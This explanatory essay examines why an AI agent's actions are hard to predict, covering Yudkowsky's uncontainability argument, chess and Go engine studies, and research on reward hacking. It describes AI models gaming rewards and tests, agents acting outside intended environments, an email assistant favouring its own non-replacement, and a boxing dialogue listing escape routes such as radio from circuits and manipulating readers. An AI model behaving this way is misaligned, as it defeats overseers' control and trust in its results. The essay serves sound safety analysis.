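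The first is to make a legal move that is especially likely to fool this opponent. Several others are familiar tricks from real-world chess, such as bribing or drugging the opponent and switching the pieces. A player could also annoy or shoot the opponent, try to cause a memory error, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. An AI might use its circuits as a radio to get onto the Internet and build a smarter agent there, which would use nanotechnology to make it look as if the AI had won. The last is to achieve the purpose of winning by some other means.

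These vary greatly in plausibility. People have bribed referees, but nobody has built that kind of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on every item being feasible, since one feasible action that the predictor has overlooked is enough to make a prediction wrong.

Not every physical effect gives an agent an option. Yudkowsky notes that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon through gravity, but it seems impossible to use this pull to control anything there. An effect matters for prediction only if the agent can use it to get something it wants.

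Because "almost all" is vague, Yudkowsky proposes that people should assign at least a 1/3 probability that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a certain mathematical proof oracle. "Cognitively uncontainable" means that people cannot hold all its possible actions in their minds. He stipulates the 1/3 figure and doesn't derive it from data or a calculation.

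Even so, the figure would greatly limit how confident a forecaster could be. Suppose a forecaster would be 95 percent sure of a prediction if the list of options were complete, and only 20 percent sure if it were not. With a one in three chance that the list is incomplete, the forecaster should be about 70 percent sure overall.

### An AI that can only prove theorems

Yudkowsky's proposed oracle is called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, after a standard set of axioms for mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms. The AI's proof goes to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier.

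Yudkowsky arrives at this design through an imagined conversation. Alice suggests an AI that only answers questions, sealed in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors also produce radio waves. Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that it could still manipulate the people who read its answers, and could learn a lot by examining its own code.

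Alice then limits the answers to a few bits. Bob worries that the AI could also convey information by *when* it answers, so Alice fixes the time. She suggests asking it which of two policies would be better for getting the world out of danger from AI. The AI would have only two possible answers, but Bob thinks it could use either to steer the world towards a hostile AI. Alice and Bob know both possible answers but cannot work out everything that would follow from them.

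Bob accepts that the theorem-proving version might work. The AI cannot get a 1 for a statement that has no proof, assuming the verifier and the axioms are sound. Its only choice that people would notice is whether to supply a proof it can find. But he thinks this AI would be nearly useless for making the world safer, because people rarely know exactly which theorem they need. Alice answers that it could advance mathematics a great deal. An AI that could also suggest theorems would be more useful, but it would again have many ways to influence people.

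### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Optimisers have found useful actions that their designers never thought of, even with simple equipment. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to design circuits with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates many candidate designs, scores them and makes new ones by varying and combining the best.

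Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without capacitors, the components that normally control the timing. The algorithm could set switches on a circuit board to connect ten transistors in different ways. A computer tested each design on the real board and scored its output. Since a random circuit was very unlikely to oscillate, the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

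Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

The designers knew every switch the algorithm could set, but they didn't know what every combination would do in that laboratory. One of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Some circuits in earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in.

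### A winning move far away

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar surprise from 1997, when students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe, on an infinite board. Most programs searched for good moves in the usual way, but one was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm.

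The network could choose squares extremely far away because it used an exponential function to encode its moves. It evolved to play such a move right away, which won many games. The opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. For example, a program that stores every square in between would have to store a trillion squares for a move a million rows and a million columns away.

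Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", though the board was supposed to have no edge. Someone reasoning only from the rules would have expected a good player to avoid them, since a mark so far from the others doesn't help complete a line. A person had to know how the opponents' programs stored the board to predict the move.

Closing one loophole may also reveal another. In a project described in the same paper, physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model didn't forbid. After they fixed the model, the algorithm found an arrangement that violated a different law of physics.

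We can't infer from these stories how often optimisers surprise their designers. The organisers chose 32 stories from 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection, and researchers had little reason to submit experiments in which nothing unexpected happened.

### Language models with tools

Many of today's AI agents can write and run code. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that this gives them a highly flexible way to interact with their environment, which creates many new opportunities to solve a task in unintended ways. Even if such an agent can only run a command or submit an answer at each step, the command can be almost any text, so knowing the two options does little to narrow down what the agent might do.

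Designers often miss some of these possibilities even when they look for them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried out tasks on people and language models to make the tasks hard to cheat on. Newer models still found ways to raise their scores without doing the work as intended (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).

Forbidding an action in the instructions doesn't remove it from the option set. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for different versions of a prompt. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt, 70 percent when the prompt said not to reward hack, and 95 percent when it asked for only the methods the designer had probably intended.

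Even in a board game, an agent can do more than make legal moves if it has access to the computer the game runs on. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) credit Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) with demonstrating such exploits in a toy chess setting. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes language models that altered a game of tic-tac-toe instead of playing it. When told not to lose, models frequently quit the game to avoid moves that might lead to a loss, an option that a count of the free squares would miss.

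Later studies found that models differ widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), overall rates of exploitation ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, and every frontier model exploited flaws at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent.

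It is unclear whether more capable models do this more often. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models did it less often, while Rogero's survey describes mixed results across studies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents being tested had acted outside their intended environments.

An observer may also need to watch an agent for some time to discover what it can do. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in text games and had models play ten games of the word-guessing game Wordle in a row. Three of the five models used the loophole, often only after several games. Once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. An observer who watched only the first few games might therefore have thought that the model could only guess words. Seeing it use the loophole once could have made its later games much easier to predict.

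### Surprises within a short list

An AI's behaviour can be surprising even when the list of options is complete. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, an AI email assistant can only tell the user to read each message or to ignore it. One message suggests replacing the assistant with a better one. If the model says to ignore this message more often than a similar one about replacing a different assistant, the researchers count the difference as exploitation. Someone who predicted wrongly here would have known both options but misjudged what the model was pursuing.

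In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found similar surprises in text versions of DeepMind's gridworlds. They told the models which moves were available, but not the goal. In a boat race, the designers wanted the agent to go round a circuit, and rewarded it for stepping on arrow tiles along the way. GPT-5-mini instead kept stepping onto one arrow tile and back off it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the same moves but completed laps.

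In the off-switch environment, the same Qwen model walked onto the tile that would shut it down because it mistook the tile for an item to collect. After being shut down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up." Its score wrongly suggested that it accepted being interrupted. To predict its move, a person had to know what it believed about the tile, and a longer list of options would not have helped.

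An agent may also look for options that it doesn't have. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answers instead of working them out, mainly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a "learned shortcut" from training environments where answers did leak, and doesn't consider it a sign of intelligence. If that is right, a person who knew how a model was trained could predict such attempts without being as good at programming as the model.

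### What the agent can search for

One reply to Yudkowsky's argument is that an option counts only if the agent can represent it and search for it. This explains why even a novice can be sure that a chess program won't knock over the board. The program searches only legal moves and cannot represent the table or the opponent's temper. It also scores each move on its own internal board, so knocking over the real one could not improve a score.

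The five-in-a-row player fits this reply. It could play a move millions of squares away only because its designer had given it a way to specify such squares. If its output had covered only the 225 squares of a 15-by-15 area, that trick could not have evolved.

Bird and Layzell similarly argue that in a simulation, the experimenter limits how an agent can interact with its environment, because someone has to program each interaction. An evolutionary algorithm that tested its circuits in a simulation without radio waves could never have produced a radio. Their algorithm tested circuits on a real board, so anything in the room that affected the circuits could influence which ones it produced.

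But an agent doesn't need to understand an option to use it. The evolutionary algorithm had no concept of a radio, but it produced one because some switch settings happened to work as a radio and earned a good score. A predictor should therefore ask what an agent can output and whether it learns from the real-world effects of those outputs, as well as what it can represent. A simple chess program can output only moves, which it evaluates on a simulated board. A language model that can run commands can output far more, and may have learned from many examples of what commands do.

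An agent in a simulation can do only what the code allows, but that may be more than the designers intended. Lehman and colleagues describe the video game NERO, in which evolving robots were supposed to learn to walk around walls. The robots instead learned a wiggle that let them walk up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. A person can check all the code of a simple tic-tac-toe program for such bugs, but would struggle to do so for a modern game engine.

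The reply is also weaker if the agent can reason about the machine it runs on. Yudkowsky points out that every game and every computer is embedded in the extremely complicated real world. An agent that knows this can look for actions that affect the world outside the game. In his notes on the *rich domain*, he advises people working on advanced AI to assume that it could find the tiniest loophole in their reasoning. He therefore recommends that they be conservative about calling a domain narrow and flag every argument that depends on the domain being narrow.

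### Strategies nobody would recognise

A person might list the agent's best action and still dismiss it. Arbital's account of *strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th century might cool a house. They could suggest building it somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not think of an air conditioner.

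A person from the 10th century wouldn't expect an air conditioner to work, even if they saw an exact blueprint of one. It compresses a gas, which heats up and gives off its heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. To see why this works, they would have to learn how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

An agent is *strongly uncontainable* in a domain if it can use strategies that people wouldn't expect to work, even if they knew exactly what the strategies involved, unless someone also explained further facts about the world. In such a domain, people with a complete list of the agent's options would still fail to predict its choice, because they would rank that option too low. The evolved oscillators show a mild version of this problem. Bird and Layzell found it difficult to explain exactly how the circuits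 worked, and a simulation didn't oscillate even though it included all the stray electrical effects they expected.

The case for expecting strong uncontainability rests partly on history. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, even though they were equally human, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of the universe. Some domains are also complicated and poorly understood. Human psychology is one, and newly discovered ways to exploit it have often surprised people.

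People understand some domains well enough to rule out some options. They can be confident, for example, that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold using ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens, is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that allows faster-than-light travel, because such travel would make the absence of aliens even harder to explain.

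Strong uncontainability therefore depends on the domain as well as the agent, and logical tic-tac-toe is an exception. A computational sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can affect. Arbital leaves open whether the highest reasonable probability of having truly contained a sandboxed AI with no rich way to communicate is closer to 20 percent or 80 percent.

### Options people have no concepts for

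In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that fit human concepts poorly or not at all. A person from the 10th century could at least learn how an air conditioner works, but humans might be unable to understand some of these options. No human can give an example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of, so he imagines people who serve ants.

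In one of his stories, people get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. The ants might expect this to protect them, but the people breed anteaters on huge farms, release them next to the colonies and then spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants could not have predicted this, because they have no concept of an anteater farm and could not understand one even if somebody explained it.

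The ants might try to solve this by allowing only actions they can recognise. In another story, the ants let people lead a sick ant away from its colony but not develop a drug against the fungus that is killing the ants, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer adds that even recognisable actions might have purposes the ants don't see. For example, people could lead ants towards an anteater to enjoy killing the anteater at the last moment.

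The analogy assumes that AI would be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, and Conitzer considers reasons to doubt this. One is that a superintelligence might understand each topic only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study, so people could follow its options with enough time and help. He is sceptical of this possibility, partly because quantum physics already seems to be near the limit of what people can grasp intuitively. He finds it more realistic that an AI might greatly exceed people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, while understanding other things less well. People might then be able to understand everything the AI could do, but not quickly enough to predict what it would do next.

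## Why does predicting an AI's moves fail as the environment grows?

Predicting an AI's moves becomes harder as the environment grows because people can examine only a small part of what might happen. An agent that examines more, or judges positions better, can find good moves that people miss. Small errors also add up when people predict a long series of moves. But many single moves remain predictable even when the agent plays much better than the person predicting them, and someone with a copy of its program may be able to predict its moves without understanding the game.

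### How quickly the possibilities multiply

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35⁴, or roughly 1.5 million, possible sequences of two moves by each player. For four moves by each player, there are more than two trillion. Most of these sequences contain moves that no good player would consider, but a predictor has to recognise the bad moves to rule them out.

Errors also accumulate over a sequence of moves. Suppose a predictor names the right move 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of naming 40 moves in a row correctly is then 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent. For an even chance of getting all 40 right, the predictor would have to be right 98.3 percent of the time.

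A predictor who sees each move before predicting the next would still get 36 of the 40 right on average. Someone who had to write down all 40 in advance would do worse, because after their first mistake, which would come at about the tenth move on average, their later predictions might be about positions that never arise.

Counting an agent's possible strategies makes small environments look harder to predict than they are. An agent with four actions in each of 16 situations has 4¹⁶ strategies, or about 4.3 billion, but nobody has to compare them all. If the agent can never return to an earlier situation, backward induction needs only 64 values, one for each action in each situation. A seventeenth situation would raise the number of strategies to about 17 billion but add only four values.

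An AI's chess moves are hard to predict because each extra move leads to many positions that the predictor hasn't yet considered. Unlike the race to 3,000,000, chess has no simple rule that covers them all.

The same thing happens in much simpler games. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimates that four-in-a-row on a 36-square board has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Koujalgi and colleagues had people predict an AI's moves on a board of the same size. At one position per second, a person could go through all 5,478 positions in tic-tac-toe in an hour and a half, but would need about 380 million years for those in four-in-a-row.

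### How far ahead people look

Nobody can observe how far ahead a player is thinking, so van Opheusden and colleagues built a computer model of a player and fitted it to each person's choices. The model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row. It then extends whichever line of play looks best for both sides and drops the branches that look poor. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do. In games between 40 participants, the fitted models correctly predicted 41 percent of the moves not used for fitting.

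The researchers defined planning depth as the length of the best line the model had found, counting both players' moves. The models fitted people best at a depth of four to six moves. From an empty board, there are about 45 million possible sequences of five moves, so people who look that far ahead must ignore nearly all of them.

The estimate that people plan four to six moves ahead is probably too high. Participants' own accounts and earlier studies suggested lower numbers. The model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, while people tend to stop. A version with a better stopping rule gave lower estimates. The later moves in a person's plan are also vaguer than the first few.

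Practice helped a little. Over five sessions, 30 participants learned to look about one move further ahead. They also overlooked fewer patterns, which contributed slightly more to their improvement than looking further ahead did. People with 20 seconds per move planned further ahead than people with five, but they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

When people meet a game for the first time, they seem to look only one move ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, used 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. They compared three models of a player:

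- the Intuitive Gamer looks one move ahead and prefers moves that advance its own line or block the opponent's;
- the Expert Gamer looks about five moves ahead and judges positions more skilfully;
- the Random Gamer picks any free square.

In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games against each other. The Intuitive Gamer explained their moves best in 37 of 41 games. Late in a game, models that looked further ahead did about as well, perhaps because people find it easier to think ahead when fewer squares are free.

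Another 314 people watched videos of these matches, which stopped at a certain point, and judged where the player would move next. They did this for 249 positions without having played the games themselves. The researchers compared their forecasts with each model's using this measure:

distance = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

P(a) is the probability that people gave to move a, Q(a) is the probability that the model gave it, and the sum runs over all moves. The distance is 0 if the two forecasts are identical and 1 if no move has a probability above 0 in both.

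The Intuitive Gamer came closest to people's forecasts. The Random Gamer's distance was 0.09 greater and the Expert Gamer's 0.15 greater, so people's forecasts were closer to an even spread over all free squares than to the choices of a player who looks five moves ahead. This is partly because the Expert Gamer often put most of its probability on a few moves that beginners find counterintuitive, and the measure penalises confident disagreement heavily. In other positions, the Expert Gamer calculated that every move loses against perfect play, so it scored the moves equally and spread its probability widely, while people still expected a particular move.

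The people in this experiment were predicting other beginners, so looking one move ahead was sensible. It would work badly for predicting an agent that looks five moves ahead. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have looked further if the researchers had told them that the player was an expert.

### The Deep Blue argument

Vinge's Principle comes from a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to work out everything the character would do.

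Arbital applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. So to build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to intuit its exact moves.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned this into a general proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

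1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

He concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals.

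The third step doesn't hold in every environment. A child who predicts a superintelligence's moves in tic-tac-toe can make the same moves and so match it at that game, where both play as well as possible. The superintelligence can still be far ahead at everything else.

The argument works if it is about one environment at a time. Suppose an agent gets better results in some game than a person can with the same time and tools. If the person could predict all the agent's moves, they could copy them and get the same results, so they must be unable to predict at least some of the moves. This version doesn't apply to games in which the agent has no advantage, however intelligent it is.

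Yampolskiy writes that unpredictability is especially pronounced for superintelligence in novel domains. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he grants that people can verify a static tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and he calls such a program fully controllable and explainable. But he was discussing simple programs and did not consider a superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe.

### How many moves have to be surprising?

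The argument rules out predicting every move, but it doesn't establish how many predictions must be wrong. Suppose a chess player would choose the same move as an agent on 39 of 40 turns and lose their queen on the other. The agent would beat them in nearly every game, even though the player would predict 97.5 percent of its moves.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict an AI's moves better than chance, and sees his result as a general limit on how much better. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the predictor. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample, because a player who already plays perfectly doesn't become more surprising by becoming more intelligent.

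He also quotes people who disagree with claims of unpredictability, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Michael Nielsen. They argue that people could still predict some large-scale features of a world with superintelligence, or rule some out. This is compatible with the proof because the proof covers only specific decisions.

### Running a copy

Someone who has the agent's program can predict its move by running the program and reading the output. A person could do this for a chess engine without knowing how the pieces move. Chung and colleagues predicted agents in Sokoban by running a copy.

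Chess cheats who secretly copy an engine's moves play as well as the engine, so the main step of the Deep Blue argument is sound. But copying doesn't make them any better at chess. A defender of Yampolskiy's proof could count the person and the computer as a single, smarter predictor, but the proof would then show only that people cannot predict a superintelligence without help.

Yampolskiy supports his case with two results from computer science. The first, Rice's theorem, implies that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever produce a given output. But predicting one chess program that always chooses a move within a fixed time doesn't require a method that works for every program. The second is Stephen Wolfram's *computational irreducibility*, the claim that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. But a person can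 still run such a program to see what it does.

Running a copy can fail for a more ordinary reason, which is that some programs choose partly at random. The chess engine Stockfish does this when it plays below full strength. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating in chess, describes 100,000 games in which the engine played with this kind of randomness. The researchers measured how varied the sequences from move 15 to move 20 were by their entropy:

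H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of games that contained sequence i. The entropy was 16.584 bits, the same as if the engine had chosen evenly among 2^16.584, or about 98,000, sequences. The maximum for 100,000 games is 100,000 sequences, so almost every game was different. To predict one of them, a person would need the engine's random numbers as well as its program.

A copy also has to receive the same information as the original. In chess, that is little more than the position and the time on the clock. For an agent that reads the news or talks to customers, it might require copying the whole environment too.

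### How often people and engines choose the same move

Chess gives a rough idea of how often people find a stronger player's moves on their own. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) took games from the website Lichess and checked how often an engine would have made the same move as the human player. They used players rated from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average was 1525), with about 500,000 positions for each 100-point band. They left out the fastest games and the opening moves, which many players know by heart.

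The chess engine Stockfish chose the same move as the human player 33 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the player's rating and how far ahead the engine could look. The strongest version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, reached 46 percent. With 35 legal moves, two players who chose at random would agree about 3 percent of the time.

Better players agreed with Stockfish only slightly more often. When the engine looked 15 moves ahead, it matched players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than players rated 1100, even though a player with an 800-point advantage would win almost every game. With some versions of Leela, the players' ratings made no difference.

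These figures measure how often players chose the same move as Stockfish, not how well they could predict its moves. The players were trying to win, usually with only a few minutes on the clock, and had no reason to think about what Stockfish would do. Someone who had an hour and knew the engine's habits might predict more of its moves. But a person who knows that the engine is stronger may distrust the obvious move and reject a correct prediction.

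If a person predicted the engine's moves by picking the move they would make themselves, and matched it 41 percent of the time, they would get about 16 of 40 moves right. Their chance of getting any given five moves in a row right would be only about 1 percent, assuming each move is independent of the others.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate how much better the best move was than the second best. The larger the gap, the more often Leela's move matched the human's. In many positions with a single good move, that move is obvious, such as recapturing after the opponent takes a piece. People in the 36-square game also predicted best when the agent could win at once.

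Strong players are also poor predictors of each other. The researchers compared the moves that different programs chose in the same positions:

| Programs compared | Same move |
|---|---|
| Stockfish looking 11 moves ahead and 15 moves ahead | 69% |
| Two strong versions of Leela | 62% |
| Strongest Leela and Stockfish looking 15 moves ahead | 47% |
| Stockfish looking 1 move ahead and 15 moves ahead | 45% |

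The chess engines Leela and Stockfish disagreed in more than half the positions, although both were far stronger than the people whose games the positions came from. According to Vinge's Principle, predicting all of a player's moves requires being able to play at least as well as that player. But that ability isn't enough, because many positions have several moves of nearly equal value, and two equally strong players can often choose different ones.

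Knowing how a player usually behaves can therefore help more in predicting their moves than being good at the game. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network called Maia on human games instead of games against itself. Without looking ahead, it predicted human moves 46 to 53 percent of the time, which was better than either engine. Adding a search for good moves lowered its accuracy by five to ten percentage points.

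### Move 37

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made the best-known surprising move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Move 37 astonished both the commentators and Lee. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call it exceptionally strong and novel in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

The commentators could see every free point on the Go board, including the one AlphaGo chose. The board has 361 points, and more than 300 were still free. The commentators also knew that AlphaGo's goal was to win, but they misjudged how good the move was, as someone from the 10th century might misjudge the blueprint of an air conditioner.

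One famous AlphaGo move shows that expert knowledge of Go, built up over a very long time, had not reached the performance ceiling. An agent could still find better moves than the experts had thought of, which is the condition Vinge's Principle requires. We can't infer from that one move how often AlphaGo surprised people, since observers had little reason to discuss the moves they expected.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

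Experts can also study the agent and try to learn what it knows, some of which may already be familiar to them. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, taught itself chess without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read from its neural network after training.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible lines of play. The researchers compared the activity inside its network along the line it chose with the activity along lines it rejected. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that is consistently higher for the chosen line:

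minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, keeps the concept simple by making most of those numbers zero. For concepts that describe things AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers then tested whether they could teach each concept to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and checked whether it found the right moves in new positions. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then dropped 27 percent of the remaining concepts because patterns in human games could explain them about as well as patterns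 in AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last stage. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, including the lines of play it had calculated but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

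| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

All four improved, and together they nearly doubled their success rate. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues regard their study as a proof of concept because it had only four participants. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves, although the researchers think players at this level already do. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to distinguish learning to look for strange moves from learning the concepts.

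The scores also don't show how well grandmasters would predict AlphaZero in an ordinary game. The researchers took the concepts from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so the puzzles were unusually hard, and the grandmasters would presumably have matched it more often in other positions. The teaching test had the opposite effect, because it kept only the concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, and the many it eliminated may be harder for people to learn too.

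Even after studying, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. One of the puzzles suggests why. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The benefit of this detour appears only several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That is normally a terrible exchange, but here it leaves White ahead because Black's pawn has moved. White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

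Black takes the queen on the tenth move of this line, counting both players' moves. A grandmaster who has learned the idea may know to consider the detour, but they still have to calculate that far to be sure that AlphaZero will choose it.

This kind of study narrows the gap by making the predictor a better player, as we would expect from Vinge's Principle. A grandmaster who could find all of AlphaZero's best moves could also play as well as AlphaZero. Learning an agent's habits is different, because someone who knows which of two equally good moves the agent tends to prefer can predict it better without playing any better.

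## What can be predicted when the moves cannot?

People can often predict the result an agent will bring about even when they cannot predict its moves. This is *outcome prediction*, and it works when people know the agent's goal and the agent is good enough to reach it from where it starts. If the agent has only a few options, people can also narrow down the possible outcomes by working out what would follow from each option, even if they don't know which it will choose.

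### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

RandomBlue, an imaginary chess player from Arbital, picks each move at random, using the probabilities a person assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The person therefore assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

A person who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. Over 40 such turns, they make 800 forecasts, and exactly 40 of them, or 5 percent, come true. But they would have made the same forecasts, and been just as well calibrated, for a player who was trying to lose.

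These forecasts lack *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely moves from unlikely ones. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky uses a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions to explain how discrimination differs from calibration. One person is 90 percent sure of each answer and gets nine right, and another is 80 percent sure and gets eight right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first discriminates better.

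If every move has a 5 percent chance, RandomBlue plays at random and a beginner can beat it. Better forecasts make it play better, but still not well. Suppose that on every turn the person gives 81 percent to one move and 1 percent to each of the other 19. In a 40-move game, RandomBlue will play one of the unlikely moves seven or eight times on average. The chance that it never plays one is about one in 4,600.

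If the person is well calibrated, Deep Blue will also play the unlikely moves seven or eight times per game on average, but it will do so when it has found a better move.

Yudkowsky's original version of this thought experiment used his own forecasts of Garry Kasparov's moves. Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, argued that the randomised player would be even worse than he is, because he would play the best move he could see on every turn, while the randomised player would do so only some of the time.

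### What a surprising move means

Suppose Deep Blue gives up its queen for no visible reason. The person had thought this move would give Deep Blue a 5 percent chance of winning and that another move would give it 60 percent. Deep Blue plays a move z only if it calculates that z has a higher expected value than every alternative:

EU(z) > EU(y) for every other legal move y

So Deep Blue must have rated the queen sacrifice above the move that looked best. That move could have been much worse than it looked, but the sacrifice also had to beat the remaining 18 moves. It is more likely that the sacrifice is much stronger than the person thought, so they should now expect to lose sooner.

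If RandomBlue gives up its queen, the person's low opinion of the move still stands, so they should expect to win sooner.

It may seem impossible to make the same forecast for every move but a different one for the result. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

P(game) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding this up over all the games that Deep Blue wins would give its overall chance of winning, and RandomBlue would get exactly the same figure. The person's beliefs about Deep Blue therefore contradict each other. They can't see where, because with 20 options on each of 80 turns, there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible games, too many for anyone to do the sum.

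In tic-tac-toe, a person can work out the good moves. When O can safely take any of four edges, someone who understands the game gives each edge a 25 percent chance and each corner 0 percent. A player that chose its moves at random using those probabilities would still draw the game, just as a perfect player would. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that, likewise, a randomised version of a player clever enough to solve chess would be as strong as the original. Predicting the outcome is therefore most useful in environments too large for a person to work out the moves.

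### What an outcome forecast rests on

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, even without knowing where in the city they start.

The forecaster needs to know that his friend wants to catch the flight, plans well enough to reach the airport, and knows the city. If any of these is false, the forecast may fail even though the available turns at each junction are the same.

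Yudkowsky also imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would predict the same move for either of them in any position. When he calls Kasparov the better player, he means that he expects the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won.

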